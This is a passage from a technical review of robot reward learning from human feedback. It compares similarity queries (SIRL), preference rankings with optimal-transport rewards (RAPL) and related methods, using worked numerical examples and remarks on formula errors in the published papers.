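The encoders trained on preferences were often worse than the random network. In GridRobot, the one trained on 50 people's comparisons predicted the true features less accurately than random weights. With 100 answers in total, each person had contributed only two. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that happen to accompany the preferred paths, and that a wrongly biased encoder is a worse starting point than an unbiased one. The random network was also a stronger baseline than it sounds. When measuring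 preference accuracy, the researchers let every encoder except SIRL's keep training, because the others worked better that way. Using the random encoder therefore amounted to learning the reward from scratch.

These simulations favor SIRL in two ways. First, the simulated person judges similarity by exactly the four features that the tests look for, weights them equally and makes no mistakes. Second, similarity queries can provide more information for the same number of answers. A thousand similarity answers can carry up to 1,585 bits and require people to watch 50% more paths than a thousand comparisons, which can carry up to 1,000 bits.

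### What happened with ten real people

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. The researchers removed the human figure from JacoRobot and kept only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. They explained both features and gave examples of what someone might want. After some practice, each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers.

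Each participant then received a scenario, such as a smoky kitchen and an empty mug, which meant the robot should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. They answered 100 preference comparisons based on that scenario. The researchers trained a separate reward for each participant on 70 of the comparisons and tested it on the other 30, repeating this over 50 splits. They compared SIRL's encoder only with the random network, which had been the best realistic alternative in simulation.

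SIRL's encoder was twice as predictive of the two true features as the random one (p < .0001). It also led to more accurate rewards in all three tests:

| Source of the preference answers | F(1, 18) | p | Variance explained by the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 6.02 | .025 | 25% |
| The participants, each with an encoder trained on the other nine people | 4.75 | .043 | 21% |
| Simulated answers for ten reward functions | 16.11 | < .001 | 47% |

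The F statistic compares the difference between the encoders with the variation among people. The last column is F / (F + 18). Explaining a fifth to a quarter of the variance is a real effect, but Bobu and colleagues describe it as much smaller than in simulation. The random encoder is also a modest baseline, because its rewards used only the 70 comparisons from each participant, while SIRL's also used 1,000 similarity answers. The study doesn't show whether participants would have done better by spending their first session on more comparisons.

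Rewards for held-out participants, who had contributed no similarity answers, were almost as accurate as rewards for those who had. If that holds more widely, a manufacturer could train a shared encoder on similarity answers collected once from volunteers, and each new owner would only have to answer preference comparisons. But all ten participants had heard the same explanation of the same two features, which may be why their answers transferred so well.

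Participants had two complaints. The screen showed a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions, so the viewpoint changed how similar the paths looked. Some people also struggled to decide which pair was most similar when both features changed at once. Bobu and colleagues concede that they had almost "engineered" what the participants paid attention to. They also noticed that some queries took people longer than others, and suggest using response time to judge how much to trust an answer.

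### Why people hesitate over what is alike

When paths differ in two features, the answer to a similarity query depends on how much each feature matters to the person at that moment. For example, path P keeps the mug 40 cm from the laptop and 30 cm above the table. Path Q keeps it 40 cm from the laptop but only 10 cm up, and path R keeps it 20 cm from the laptop and 30 cm up. P differs from Q by 20 cm of height and from R by 20 cm of distance. Someone worried about the laptop will pair P with Q as most similar, and someone worried about smoke will pair P with R. Similarity queries are therefore less independent of preference than they look.

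*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts how philosophers and psychologists have argued about similarity for decades. Nelson Goodman held in 1972 that similarity has no single definition. In 1977 Amos Tversky pointed to evidence that people's similarity judgments depend on context and are asymmetric. For example, A can seem more like B than B seems like A, which no ordinary distance can reproduce. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still match people's judgments very well if each dimension gets a weight that suits the context.

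SIRL's distance is symmetric, and its weights do not change with context. In Nosofsky's terms, it learns a single set of weights that is a compromise across all the situations people had in mind when they answered. A reward trained on the learned features can then reweight them for each owner, unless the compromise has shrunk a feature to zero.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object to similarity queries for another reason. They think users have little motivation to answer the queries well, because the task is a chore unrelated to the users' own goals. Their method, CLEA, collects similar data while people customize a robot for themselves. Users of a small household robot called Kuri searched through 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements to design signals, such as one showing that the robot had found an item. Each search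 showed up to 100 options, and users tried the ones that interested them. CLEA treats two options that a user tried, or two that the user ignored, as more alike than one of each. It trains on these triplets with the same loss as SIRL.

Users' searches produce plenty of data at no extra effort. If a user tries 5 of 100 options, that search yields 23,275 possible triplets. But 22,325 of them treat two ignored options as alike, and people ignore options for many reasons, such as never scrolling down to them. Dennler and colleagues trained CLEA on the choices of 25 people and tested it on 42 others. It beat self-supervised features on four criteria, including the number of questions needed to learn what a person wanted. The participants also had their own preferences, so experimenters didn't have to supply them. The method needs a large library of acceptable behaviors to browse, which is easier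 to provide for sounds and head movements than for a robot arm near a laptop.

### Why rankings work for RAPL anyway

SIRL's simulations suggest that an encoder trained on preferences can be worse than a random one. RAPL also trains its encoder on preferences, but in Tian and colleagues' simulated arm tasks, its reward led to about as many successes as the ground-truth reward did.

RAPL's pre-trained network probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. The rankings adjust 16,384 weights (512 × 32) on top of a network that already recognizes objects, while SIRL's JacoRobot encoder has about 3.1 million weights, which all start out random without the autoencoder stage. But when Tian and colleagues gave direct reward prediction the same ImageNet network, trainable layer and 150 rankings as RAPL, it rarely succeeded in the arm tasks. The ImageNet network with RAPL's distance reward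 but no rankings also failed. Pre-training can also do harm, as starting from the autoencoder helped SIRL in GridRobot but hurt it in JacoRobot.

Because the distance reward is fixed, all the human answers go toward training the encoder, which could also explain RAPL's success. To test this, Tian and colleagues kept the distance reward and swapped in other encoders, including MVP, R3M and TCC. Policies trained on these rewards seldom succeeded, so the distance reward is not enough by itself. The comparison with direct reward prediction suggests that it helps once rankings have trained the encoder. A cleaner test would freeze RAPL's encoder and train an ordinary reward network on top, or apply the distance reward to the features that direct prediction learned. Tian and colleagues' baselines for the arm include neither.

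A separate experiment in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives some support to rewarding similarity to preferred behavior. An imaginary labeler prefers that a simulated arm reach its target counterclockwise, and sorts recordings into preferred and non-preferred sets without giving reasons. The method infers a reward from these sets and adds it to the known task reward. The resulting policy moved counterclockwise even though this earned less task reward. This is a toy problem, but the preference is about the arm's route, which a measure of progress would not capture.

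The number of preferences is probably the most important difference, though no experiment isolates it. Bobu and colleagues trained encoders on some people's preferences and tested them on 20 new reward functions, while Tian and colleagues tested each encoder on the simulated person who had ranked the videos. Tian and colleagues also showed that RAPL can match TCC when the person cares only about progress, but they trained a new encoder on 150 new rankings for that test. The result shows that the method can learn either preference, but it doesn't show that one encoder can serve both.

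When a robot serves only one owner, discarding features that the owner doesn't care about is an advantage. RAPL's encoder has to discard them because its distance is fixed, as with the background in the earlier calculation, and rankings from that owner train it to do so. SIRL can keep such features in its embedding because the reward it learns on top need not depend on them.

The two methods therefore suit different situations. SIRL's user study used 1,000 shared similarity answers, plus 70 comparisons to train each person's reward, while RAPL used 150 rankings for each preference. If those numbers carried over to the same task, SIRL would need fewer answers in total with 13 or more owners (1,910 against 1,950 at 13). They may not carry over, because SIRL had clean state vectors and only two features to learn, and it would probably need more answers with camera images.

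### Asking which feature decided the answer

In both similarity queries and rankings, people weigh several features at once, and the robot has to infer which ones mattered. Asking people which feature decided their answer can add as much as 2 bits of information to a comparison if there are four candidate features. Hwang and colleagues point out that earlier methods that asked this needed engineers to define the features in advance, which is hardly possible when the input is an image.

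Their own method, ReCouPLe, accepts a sentence such as "the cube is larger" along with a comparison. A frozen language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers ψ, which serves as a direction in the space of video embeddings. ReCouPLe splits a video's embedding φ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Each part contributes to the reward. Training fits the part along the reason to the person's choice. The stricter version of the method also penalizes any difference between the two videos in the remainder's contribution. Suppose a large red cube gets 3 points from size and 2 from color, and a small blue one gets 1 and −2. The large cube leads by 6 points, 4 of them from color. The penalty is 4² = 16, so training shrinks the difference in color points and leaves size to explain the choice.

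In the color-swap test on images, the accuracy of an ordinary preference-trained reward fell to 0.167 on the picking task. ReCouPLe reached 0.707 when trained on two tasks and 0.960 when trained on four. Part of the gain from adding tasks came from more varied data, because training on comparisons without reasons also improved, from 0.167 to 0.533. People may not need to give a reason for every answer. In the version of the test with state vectors, accuracy was 0.783 with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, 0.820 with reasons for all of them, and 0.540 for an ordinary reward trained without reasons. Hwang and colleagues generated all of these answers and reasons in simulation, so the results don't show how well the method works when people give vague or mistaken reasons.

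Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) did run their language studies with real people, in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. They learned rewards from comparative remarks about the robot's movement, such as "move farther from the stove". Participants rated the language-based method 23.9% higher on average than ordinary preference learning, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient.

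People can also judge one quality at a time. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two videos on each. Separate verdicts can record that one video is faster and the other safer, which a single overall verdict would hide. Comparing a pair of videos on four qualities gives up to four bits instead of one. Across four physical and two simulated tasks, the method improved on sparse rewards and overall preferences by 38 percentage points. It also keeps the qualities separate in the policy, so a user can ask for different behavior later without retraining. SIRL's shared encoder is meant to provide much the same flexibility.

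Two methods from October 2026 try to make each answer depend on only one feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot tells the person which features to consider when comparing two videos. In one task, the robot carries coffee past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table as distractors. These instructions could ease the difficulty SIRL's participants had in trading off features, but the simulated people in these experiments always follow them exactly. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot's motion stays the same and the person moves objects in the scene. If the person moves the laptop away from the robot's path, the laptop is the only possible reason for the change. Moving objects also lets people express preferences about how objects relate to one another, which they can't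 do by correcting the robot's movement.

Tian and colleagues mention language as a possible addition to RAPL. If explaining a quarter of the answers were enough there too, 150 rankings would need about 38 short explanations. ReCouPLe's calculation would not transfer directly, because it needs the video embedding and the sentence to be in the same space, and RAPL's 32 numbers are not linked to language. A simpler use of the explanations would be to check the videos. If an owner keeps giving "the blocks stayed together" as the reason, and the preferred videos also show red blocks, the next set of videos should vary the color.

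## Training the encoder on the answers

Once a person has ranked some videos, RAPL adjusts the encoder until the distances between videos agree with the rankings. In their simulated experiments, Tian and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Assemble videos of the robot doing the task well, badly and in between, so that their ground-truth rewards spread roughly evenly from low to high.
2. Draw three videos at random, and repeat until there are 150 triplets.
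3. Collect a ranking from best to worst for each triplet. The simulated person ranks by the ground-truth reward.
4. Run every frame of the three videos through the encoder, which turns each video into a sequence of embeddings.
5. Use optimal transport to measure the distance from the best video to the middle one, and from the best to the worst.
6. Change the encoder's trainable weights to raise the probability that the middle video is nearer to the best than the worst one is.
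7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 over all the triplets, then freeze the encoder before training a policy.

The encoder can learn more from random triplets because step 1 spreads the videos evenly. Suppose the person only cares whether the two blocks arrive together, and 10% of the videos show that. The encoder can learn that those videos are alike only from a triplet that contains two of them and one other video. Random draws produce this combination 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), or in about four of 150 triplets. If half the videos show the blocks arriving together, the share is 37.5%, or about 56 of 150.

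An owner has no ground-truth reward to go by, but could quickly sort the videos into three or four piles from bad to good and then draw equally from each. Tian and colleagues leave the effect of the video set to future work. They also suggest choosing the questions strategically instead of at random.

### One update

The probability in step 6 comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with distances in place of rewards:

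P = exp(−d(best, middle)) / (exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst)))

If the middle video is 0.4 from the best and the worst is 0.9 from it, P is 0.62 and the log loss, −log P, is 0.47. The loss falls at the same rate, 1 − P = 0.38 per unit of distance, whether the smaller distance shrinks or the larger one grows.

Suppose each video's embedding is a point on a line, with the best video at 0, the middle one at 0.4 and the worst at −0.9. An update moves the middle video left, toward the best, and the worst video left, away from the best. The best video moves right, twice as far as each of the others, because moving right brings it closer to the middle video and also takes it farther from the worst. With a step size of 0.1, the best video ends up 0.29 from the middle one and 1.01 from the worst, P rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.39. If the worst video were at 0.9 instead, on the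 same side as the middle one, the two effects on the best video would cancel and it would not move.

In practice the points can't move independently, because training changes weights that every image shares. In the earlier calculation, the encoder multiplied the background by w, and the fixed distance ranked a good frame above a bad one only if w was below 1/3. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and a person ranks the expert video first, a video with a different background second, and a video with a task error third. The second and third videos have squared distances of 2.25 and 1, which puts them in the wrong order, and P is 0.22. With a step size of 0.02, one update lowers w to 0.36 and the next lowers it to 0.29. The encoder now orders the three videos correctly, and it also gives the background less weight in videos that nobody has ranked.

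### What the frozen layers must already contain

The trainable linear layer has 16,384 weights, or about 16,400 parameters if each of its 32 outputs also has an adjustable offset. Each of the 150 triplets provides at most one bit of information, so the layer has more than 100 weights for every bit.

Many settings of the weights can therefore satisfy every ranking, so a perfect fit to the training answers is weak evidence that the encoder has learned the right features. A better check is to test the encoder on 30 rankings kept out of training. If it orders 24 of them correctly, its estimated accuracy is 80% with a standard error of about 7 points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from guessing.

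Training can work with so few answers because the linear layer, if it starts with random weights as is usual, roughly preserves the distances between images implied by the 512 numbers. Training on the rankings then only has to stretch some directions and shrink others.

The last step before the linear layer discards information about where objects are in the image. Near its output, ResNet-18 describes a 224 by 224 image as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, with 512 values in each cell. The linear layer receives only the average of each value over the 49 cells. Suppose one of the 512 values is 4.9 in a cell containing a block and 0 elsewhere. One block then gives an average of 0.1 wherever it is, and two blocks in different cells give 0.2 whether they are 5 cm or 30 cm apart.

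Information about the gap between the blocks can remain after this averaging only if some of the 512 values respond differently to neighboring blocks than to separate ones. This is possible because each cell draws on a wide area of the image, and RAPL's success at pushing blocks together suggests that the ImageNet network has such values.

Because of the averaging, the layer can turn down a type of feature but not a region of the picture. In the task with colored distractors, some objects are the same blue as the goal region. If a single value responds to anything blue, turning it down hides the color of those objects but also makes the goal region fainter. The encoder then has to recognize the goal by something else, such as its flat shape.

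*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies even more heavily on frozen features. Its method, VOTP, starts with a large pre-trained video model and about ten pairs of clips that people have compared. It uses optimal transport to measure how closely each unlabeled pair resembles these labeled pairs, and it gives the unlabeled pair the prevailing answer among the most similar ones. A reward network then trains on all the answers. VOTP never retrains the video model, so if the model groups clips by kitchen instead of by how the robot moves, VOTP will copy answers to the wrong pairs. RAPL needs more answers, but it can correct distances that start out wrong, as far as its linear layer allows.

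### Errors in the published formulas

Anyone who implements RAPL from the papers will run into two problems. In the extended version of 2024, Tian and colleagues define the distance between two videos as

d = −Σ c × μ

where c is the cost of matching a frame of one video to a frame of the other, μ is how much of the two frames the transport plan matches, and the sum runs over all pairs of frames. The minus sign gives similar videos a larger d than dissimilar ones, which is the wrong way round. In the example above, the distances would become −0.4 and −0.9, and P would be 0.38 instead of 0.62. Raising it would push the middle video away from the best and pull the worst one closer.

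This is almost certainly a mistake in the text. The same paper's definition of alignment requires d to be small for similar videos. The learned rewards in the experiments also rise and fall with the ground-truth reward, which would be hard to explain if the encoder had been trained with the minus sign. The sign may have been copied from the nearly identical reward formula, where it is correct. The 2023 paper gives no explicit formula for the distance between videos.

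The other problem appears in both papers. They describe the objective as maximum likelihood estimation, but the formula adds up the probabilities of the answers. Maximum likelihood multiplies them, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The two objectives can prefer different encoders:

| Encoder | P for triplet 1 | P for triplet 2 | Sum of P | Sum of log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 | −1.77 |
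| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.39 |

Adding probabilities favors A, which gets one triplet right and the other badly wrong. Adding logarithms favors B, because the logarithm heavily penalizes a confident mistake. Each triplet pushes on the encoder with a force of 1 − P when logarithms are added and P × (1 − P) when probabilities are added. For a triplet with P = 0.20, these forces are 0.80 and 0.16. Adding probabilities therefore does little to correct the triplets that the encoder gets most wrong, which is harmful if the person's answers are correct but helpful if they are mistaken.

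How much this matters depends on the cost c. Tian and colleagues give the example of cosine distance, which measures the angle between two embeddings and lies between 0 and 2. The distance between two videos is an average of these costs, so it has the same range, and P lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Frames of the same table are likely to have similar embeddings. If the two distances are 0.05 and 0.10, P is 0.51 and the two forces are 0.49 and 0.25. When P is this close to 0.5, the plain sum behaves like the logarithm with half the step size, and the choice hardly affects the result.

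The 2023 paper's formula also has a smaller inconsistency. The paper presents P as the probability of the whole ranking, but the values of P for the six possible rankings of three videos add up to 3 instead of 1. The 2024 version fixes this by describing P as the probability that the middle video is more similar to the best video than the worst video is.

Released code would show which objective produced the results. In June 2026, the 2024 paper by Tian and colleagues had a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but the page listed no linked models, datasets or demos. Someone writing their own version should use the logarithm and a positive distance, then train on a single triplet and check that the middle video moves toward the best one.

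### When quality and a distractor vary together

Suppose a lamp dims over a day of recording while the robot's performance steadily worsens. In one triplet, the middle video is one unit worse and one unit dimmer than the best, and the worst video is two units worse and two units dimmer. If the encoder multiplies quality by v and brightness by w, the squared distances from the best video are v² + w² for the middle video and 4v² + 4w² for the worst. Their difference, 3v² + 3w², depends on v and w in the same way, so training raises both weights equally. The encoder orders every triplet correctly, but the reward will drop when somebody switches off the lamp, even if the robot performs just as well.

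As with the earlier red and blue boxes, a triplet that breaks the pattern would help, but more data of the same kind would not. If the worst video has the same brightness as the best, the difference becomes 3v² − w², and training lowers w. The number of such triplets needed depends on the scale of the distances. With v and w both at 1, the encoder already orders the ordinary triplets with near certainty, so they have little effect on training, and one pattern-breaking triplet affects w² as strongly as 16 of them. With both at 0.3, one ordinary triplet has more than twice the effect of a pattern-breaking one. Under cosine distance, the encoder cannot increase the distances by enlarging its embeddings, so the set would need a larger share of pattern-breaking triplets.

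It's therefore safer to vary the distractors while recording than to rely on random sampling to separate them. Ngui and colleagues, who have people move objects in the scene, reach a similar conclusion. They report that FERL, an earlier method, can't learn some features from traces of the robot's motion alone, because the motion doesn't rule out the spurious explanation. The versions of their own method, FERRET, that learn from the scene's geometry tend to apply a feature too widely, and FERRET has not yet been tested with real users.

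### When people make mistakes

Not every wrong ranking harms the encoder. Take three videos, A, B and C, with merits of 0, −1 and −5, and an encoder that has correctly learned to place them on a line by merit. Only some of the possible rankings contradict it:

| Ranking given | What training asks for | Agrees with the correct encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | B nearer to A than C is | yes (1 < 5) |
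| C, B, A | B nearer to C than A is | yes (4 < 5) |
| B, A, C | A nearer to B than C is | yes (1 < 4) |
| B, C, A | C nearer to B than A is | no |
| A, C, B | C nearer to A than B is | no |
| C, A, B | A nearer to C than B is | no |

Three of the five wrong answers push the encoder in the wrong direction. Reversing the correct ranking does no harm, because the middle video stays in the middle. The encoder therefore learns from the rankings which videos are close in merit, but not which end of a ranking is good. That information enters later, when the reward compares the robot with an expert video, so a badly chosen expert video can lead to a bad reward even if the encoder is well trained.

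Tian and colleagues list robustness to noisy feedback as future work. One simple addition is Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers. Another is to show the person some triplets twice. If they contradict themselves on 5 of 20 repeated triplets, the videos are probably too similar to rank, and replacing them would be better than collecting more answers.

*PEARL*, a 2024 method that uses optimal transport to carry preference answers from one task to another, also has to handle wrong answers, because some of the transferred ones don't fit the new task. Its reward model estimates both the average and the uncertainty of each reward. RAPL's fixed distance provides no estimate of uncertainty.

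### When several people rank the videos

People with opposite tastes can share an encoder more easily than people who care about different things. If one owner wants the blocks together and another wants them far apart, they will rank every triplet in opposite orders, but both sets of answers can fit the same encoder, as the table shows. Each owner then needs only their own expert videos.

If one owner cares about the gap and the other about color, the first owner's rankings shrink color in the embedding and the second owner's enlarge it. Training produces a compromise, and the fixed distance then penalizes the first owner's robot for moving a block of the wrong color. Tian and colleagues leave feedback from several people to future work. Kim and colleagues fit a separate reward on top of their shared encoder for each cluster of users with similar preferences, because a reward fitted to one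 user's few labels would be unstable. A similar approach could work for RAPL, with a separate linear layer for each cluster on top of the same frozen network.

### Features that start to matter later

An encoder trained on one set of rankings may lack a feature the owner needs later. If block color varied in the ranked videos and the owner ignored it, training shrinks its effect on the embedding. A feature that never varied, such as an off-limits zone that no video enters, adds nothing to any distance in the training set, so the loss doesn't directly push the encoder to keep or remove it. The encoder might represent the zone strongly or barely at all, depending on the starting weights and on which other features share its directions in the embedding.

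RAPL has an advantage here because it trains only a small linear layer. The frozen network still produces the same 512 numbers, so a new layer can use anything the old one shrank. An owner who starts to care about color can rank the old videos again with color in mind and train another layer. If the feature doesn't vary in the old videos, as with the off-limits zone, the owner has to record new ones first.

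## Turning distances between videos into a reward

After training, the encoder turns each frame of a video into an embedding of 32 numbers. The reward comes from comparing the robot's sequence of embeddings with an expert's. RAPL compares them using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another with the least total effort. A frame-by-frame comparison would penalize a robot that starts a second late or works more slowly.

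### Frames as piles of earth

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an earthmover, treating each moment of the robot's behavior as a pile of earth and each moment of the expert's as a hole. Moving earth from a pile to a hole takes more effort the less alike the two moments are. If the robot's video has T frames and the expert's has T′, each pile weighs 1/T and each hole holds 1/T′, so the earth exactly fills the holes.

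The *cost table* C lists the price of every possible match, for example the cosine distance between the two embeddings. The *transport plan* μ lists how much earth goes from each pile to each hole. No entry can be negative, each row must add up to 1/T (all the earth leaves the pile) and each column must add up to 1/T′ (every hole fills up). The optimal plan is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

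Σ C[t, t′] × μ[t, t′]

The sum runs over all pairs of frames, and its minimum is the distance between the two videos. Suppose both videos have two frames and the costs are:

| | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each frame has weight 0.5. If the plan sends an amount p from robot frame 1 to expert frame 1, the row and column sums fix the other three entries, and the total cost is 0.85 − 1.4p. The largest possible p is 0.5, so the best plan matches frame 1 to frame 1 and frame 2 to frame 2, at a total cost of 0.15.

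The column rule stops the robot from scoring well by copying only part of the expert's video. If the robot froze at its first frame, both rows of the table would read 0.1 and 0.9. With no limit on how much each hole could hold, both frames would go to expert frame 1 and the total would be 0.1, which is better than the total for the robot that did the whole task. The column rule forces half the weight onto expert frame 2, which raises the total to 0.5. When Dadashi and colleagues gave the holes unlimited capacity, performance dropped significantly on three of their simulated walking robots.

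### Finding the plan with Sinkhorn iterations

Two videos of 100 frames have a plan with 10,000 entries, and finding the exact optimum is slow. Tian and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem:

minimize Σ C[t, t′] × μ[t, t′] − ε H(μ)

H(μ) = −Σ μ log μ is the plan's *entropy*, which is larger when the plan spreads weight over many matches. The constant ε sets how much spreading counts. Marco Cuturi introduced this shortcut in 2013, using a procedure named after the mathematician Richard Sinkhorn:

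1. Replace each cost C with exp(−C/ε), so that cheap matches get large entries.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to 1/T.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it add up to 1/T′.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, since fixing the columns disturbs the rows, until both sets of sums are right.

With ε = 0.5, step 1 turns the example into the rows (0.819, 0.165) and (0.202, 0.670). Step 2 changes them to (0.416, 0.084) and (0.116, 0.384). The columns now add up to 0.532 and 0.468 instead of 0.5 each, so step 3 scales the first down and the second up. After a few more rounds, the plan settles at 0.401 for each matching pair and 0.099 for each mismatched one. The total cost is 0.29, almost twice the true minimum, because a fifth of the weight goes to the wrong frames. With ε = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the weight goes to the right frames and the total cost is 0.151.

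The right ε depends on the size of the costs. If every cost in the table were ten times smaller, ε = 0.1 would send a third of the weight to the wrong frames. Costs between frames showing the same tabletop are likely to be small, so implementers should check typical costs before choosing ε. If ε is far too large, the plan spreads evenly over the whole cost table. Each robot frame is then scored by its average distance from all the expert's frames, so the matching has no effect.

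### The reward for each frame

The reward for a robot frame is minus the cost of moving its share of the earth:

r[t] = −Σ C[t, t′] × μ[t, t′]

The sum runs over the expert's frames only. In the example, frame 1 gets a reward of −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 and frame 2 gets −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10. The rewards over a whole episode add up to minus the distance between the videos, so a higher total reward means a smaller distance.

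Because each frame has a weight of 1/T, the rewards shrink as episodes get longer. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) multiplies them by 10. Dadashi and colleagues multiply each frame's cost by T and put the result through an exponential. For a door-opening task, their reward is 5 × exp(−T × cost), which would give the two example frames rewards of 4.52 and 4.09.

The owner usually has several expert videos. Tian and colleagues used ten in their simulations. After each episode, they compute the distance from the robot's video to every expert video and use the closest one for the reward. If half the experts steer around an off-limits zone on the left and half on the right, a robot that goes left is scored only against an expert that went left.

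An earlier method by Dadashi and colleagues pools the frames of all the demonstrations into one set and matches the robot's frames against it. A robot that goes left would then have about half of its detour matched to frames from the right-hand route, which would lower its reward. *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) pairs each robot trajectory with a randomly drawn expert one, so extra demonstrations don't add computation, but this would often compare a left-hand route with a right-hand one.

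Scoring each robot video against the closest expert video is risky because it uses the most lenient comparison available. If the blocks drift apart in one of the ten expert videos, a robot that lets them drift can match that video and score well. All ten are worth watching again before training.

### Why match a whole video instead of a goal image

XIRL computes its reward from the distance to a goal embedding, so the reward can't capture a preference for something that should happen along the way and be over by the end, even if the encoder represents it perfectly.

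Suppose a robot should lift a mug over a cable and set it down on the other side. The embedding has two numbers, the mug's progress across the table and its height. An expert video has the embeddings (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). If the robot slides the mug over the cable instead, the embeddings are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances from the goal (1, 0) add up to 1.5 for the lift and 1.25 for the slide. The goal-image reward is therefore higher for the slide, because lifting the mug moves it away from its height in the goal image.

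Optimal transport with the same squared distance gives the lift a cost of 0 and the slide a cost of 0.08, because it has to pair the slide's middle frame with an expert frame in which the mug is in the air. With this method, the whole video defines what the person wants, including the parts that the final image doesn't show.

A reward based on distances between videos works only if the encoder captures the features that matter for the task. The TCC encoder mostly captures progress, and Tian and colleagues think this is why a robot trained with it failed to push two blocks together, even with a transport reward. That reward rises whenever the robot pushes a single block toward the goal.

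### A frame's reward depends on the rest of the episode

In the two-frame example, the reward for the robot's first frame can change if its second frame changes. The first frame still costs 0.1 to match with expert frame 1 and 0.9 with expert frame 2. If the second frame is now an exact copy of expert frame 1, its costs are 0 and 0.9. Matching the frames in order then costs 0.5 in total, while crossing them costs 0.45, so the best plan crosses them. The robot's first frame now gets a reward of −0.45 instead of −0.05, although the image is identical.

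The term r(f(oᵗ)) in RAPL's training objective is shorthand, because the reward depends on the embeddings of all the frames in the episode. The same image can therefore score differently in two episodes. Papagiannis and Li point out that this can make the reward hard to maximize. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn to predict future reward from the current situation, and their predictions are less reliable when the reward also depends on the rest of the episode.

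The optimal plan also can't be computed until the episode ends, so Haldar and colleagues compute all the rewards then and store them with the recorded images for reuse. Their encoder keeps changing while the policy trains, which would make the rewards drift, so they compute rewards with a copy of the encoder that they update only every 20,000 steps. RAPL avoids this drift by freezing its encoder before policy training, but a frame's reward still depends on the rest of its episode.

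Dadashi and colleagues avoid the wait with a *greedy* plan. As soon as a frame arrives, its earth goes to the nearest holes that still have room. In the changed example, the robot's first frame fills expert frame 1 and gets −0.05. The exact copy that follows must then go to expert frame 2 and gets −0.45. The greedy distance is therefore 0.5, slightly above the true distance of 0.45. It can never be smaller than the true distance, so pushing it down also limits the true distance. In their experiments with walking robots, the two stayed close. A frame's reward still depends on earlier frames, but no longer on later ones.

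### Where earlier methods got their encoders

Optimal transport needs a measure of how similar two moments are. The imitation methods that preceded RAPL obtained this measure in different ways, none of which involved asking people what matters.

In its main experiments, Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), Dadashi and colleagues' method, computed Euclidean distances from the numerical states and actions of six simulated robots, dividing each number by its standard deviation in the expert demonstrations. This is a simple guess at what matters, giving more weight to numbers that the expert holds steady. Removing the weighting significantly reduced performance on every robot except one. The weighted version of PWIL outperformed a strong competing method on four of the six robots, matched it on one and did worse on one. It taught a simulated humanoid to run from a single demonstration,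 sampled at one moment in 20.

The same rule could fail badly when a feature tracks a distractor such as lighting. If the lighting never changed while the expert was recording, brightness would have a tiny standard deviation and therefore a huge weight, so a passing cloud could affect the reward more than the robot's behavior does.

For door opening, Dadashi and colleagues trained a TCC encoder on only the images from 25 human demonstrations. Policies trained on the resulting reward consistently opened the door, even though its location changed between episodes. So TCC with optimal transport, which failed at pushing blocks together, works when the person only wants the task finished.

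Papagiannis and Li's Sinkhorn imitation learning alternates between training its encoder to increase the Sinkhorn distance between the robot and the expert and training its policy to reduce it. On five simulated robots, it performed about as well as the best existing methods and beat them in some settings. Its inputs were states and actions, and the same approach would be risky with camera images. If the expert's videos were recorded in the morning and the robot's in the afternoon, emphasizing brightness would be an easy way to increase the distance, so training would strengthen the kind of feature that RAPL's rankings are meant to weaken.

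Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), a method from Haldar and colleagues, gets its encoder from *behavior cloning*, which trains a network to output the actions the expert took. The encoder learns whatever helps predict those actions. Reinforcement learning then starts from the cloned policy, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to it. The penalty weakens as the algorithm estimates that the new policy's actions are better than the cloned policy's.

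On 20 simulated tasks, ROT reached 90% of the expert's performance 7.8 times faster on average than the strongest alternatives. On a physical arm, it trained on each of 14 tasks, such as hanging a mug and stacking cups, with one demonstration and an hour of practice. Across 20 starting positions per task, ROT succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for the cloned policy alone.

Most of ROT's components are separate from the transport reward, so the more informative comparison is with a version that kept the cloning and the penalty but replaced optimal transport with a reward from a network trained to tell the robot's behavior from the expert's. That version succeeded 14.6% of the time. This suggests a fixed matching rule is much easier to learn from in an hour than a reward that keeps changing. ROT did much worse on two tasks than on the others: pressing a switch and the hardest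 version of putting a peg into a box. Haldar and colleagues think the camera may not show whether the robot has succeeded, because a peg behind the box looks much like a peg inside it. If so, no encoder could recover that information from the image.

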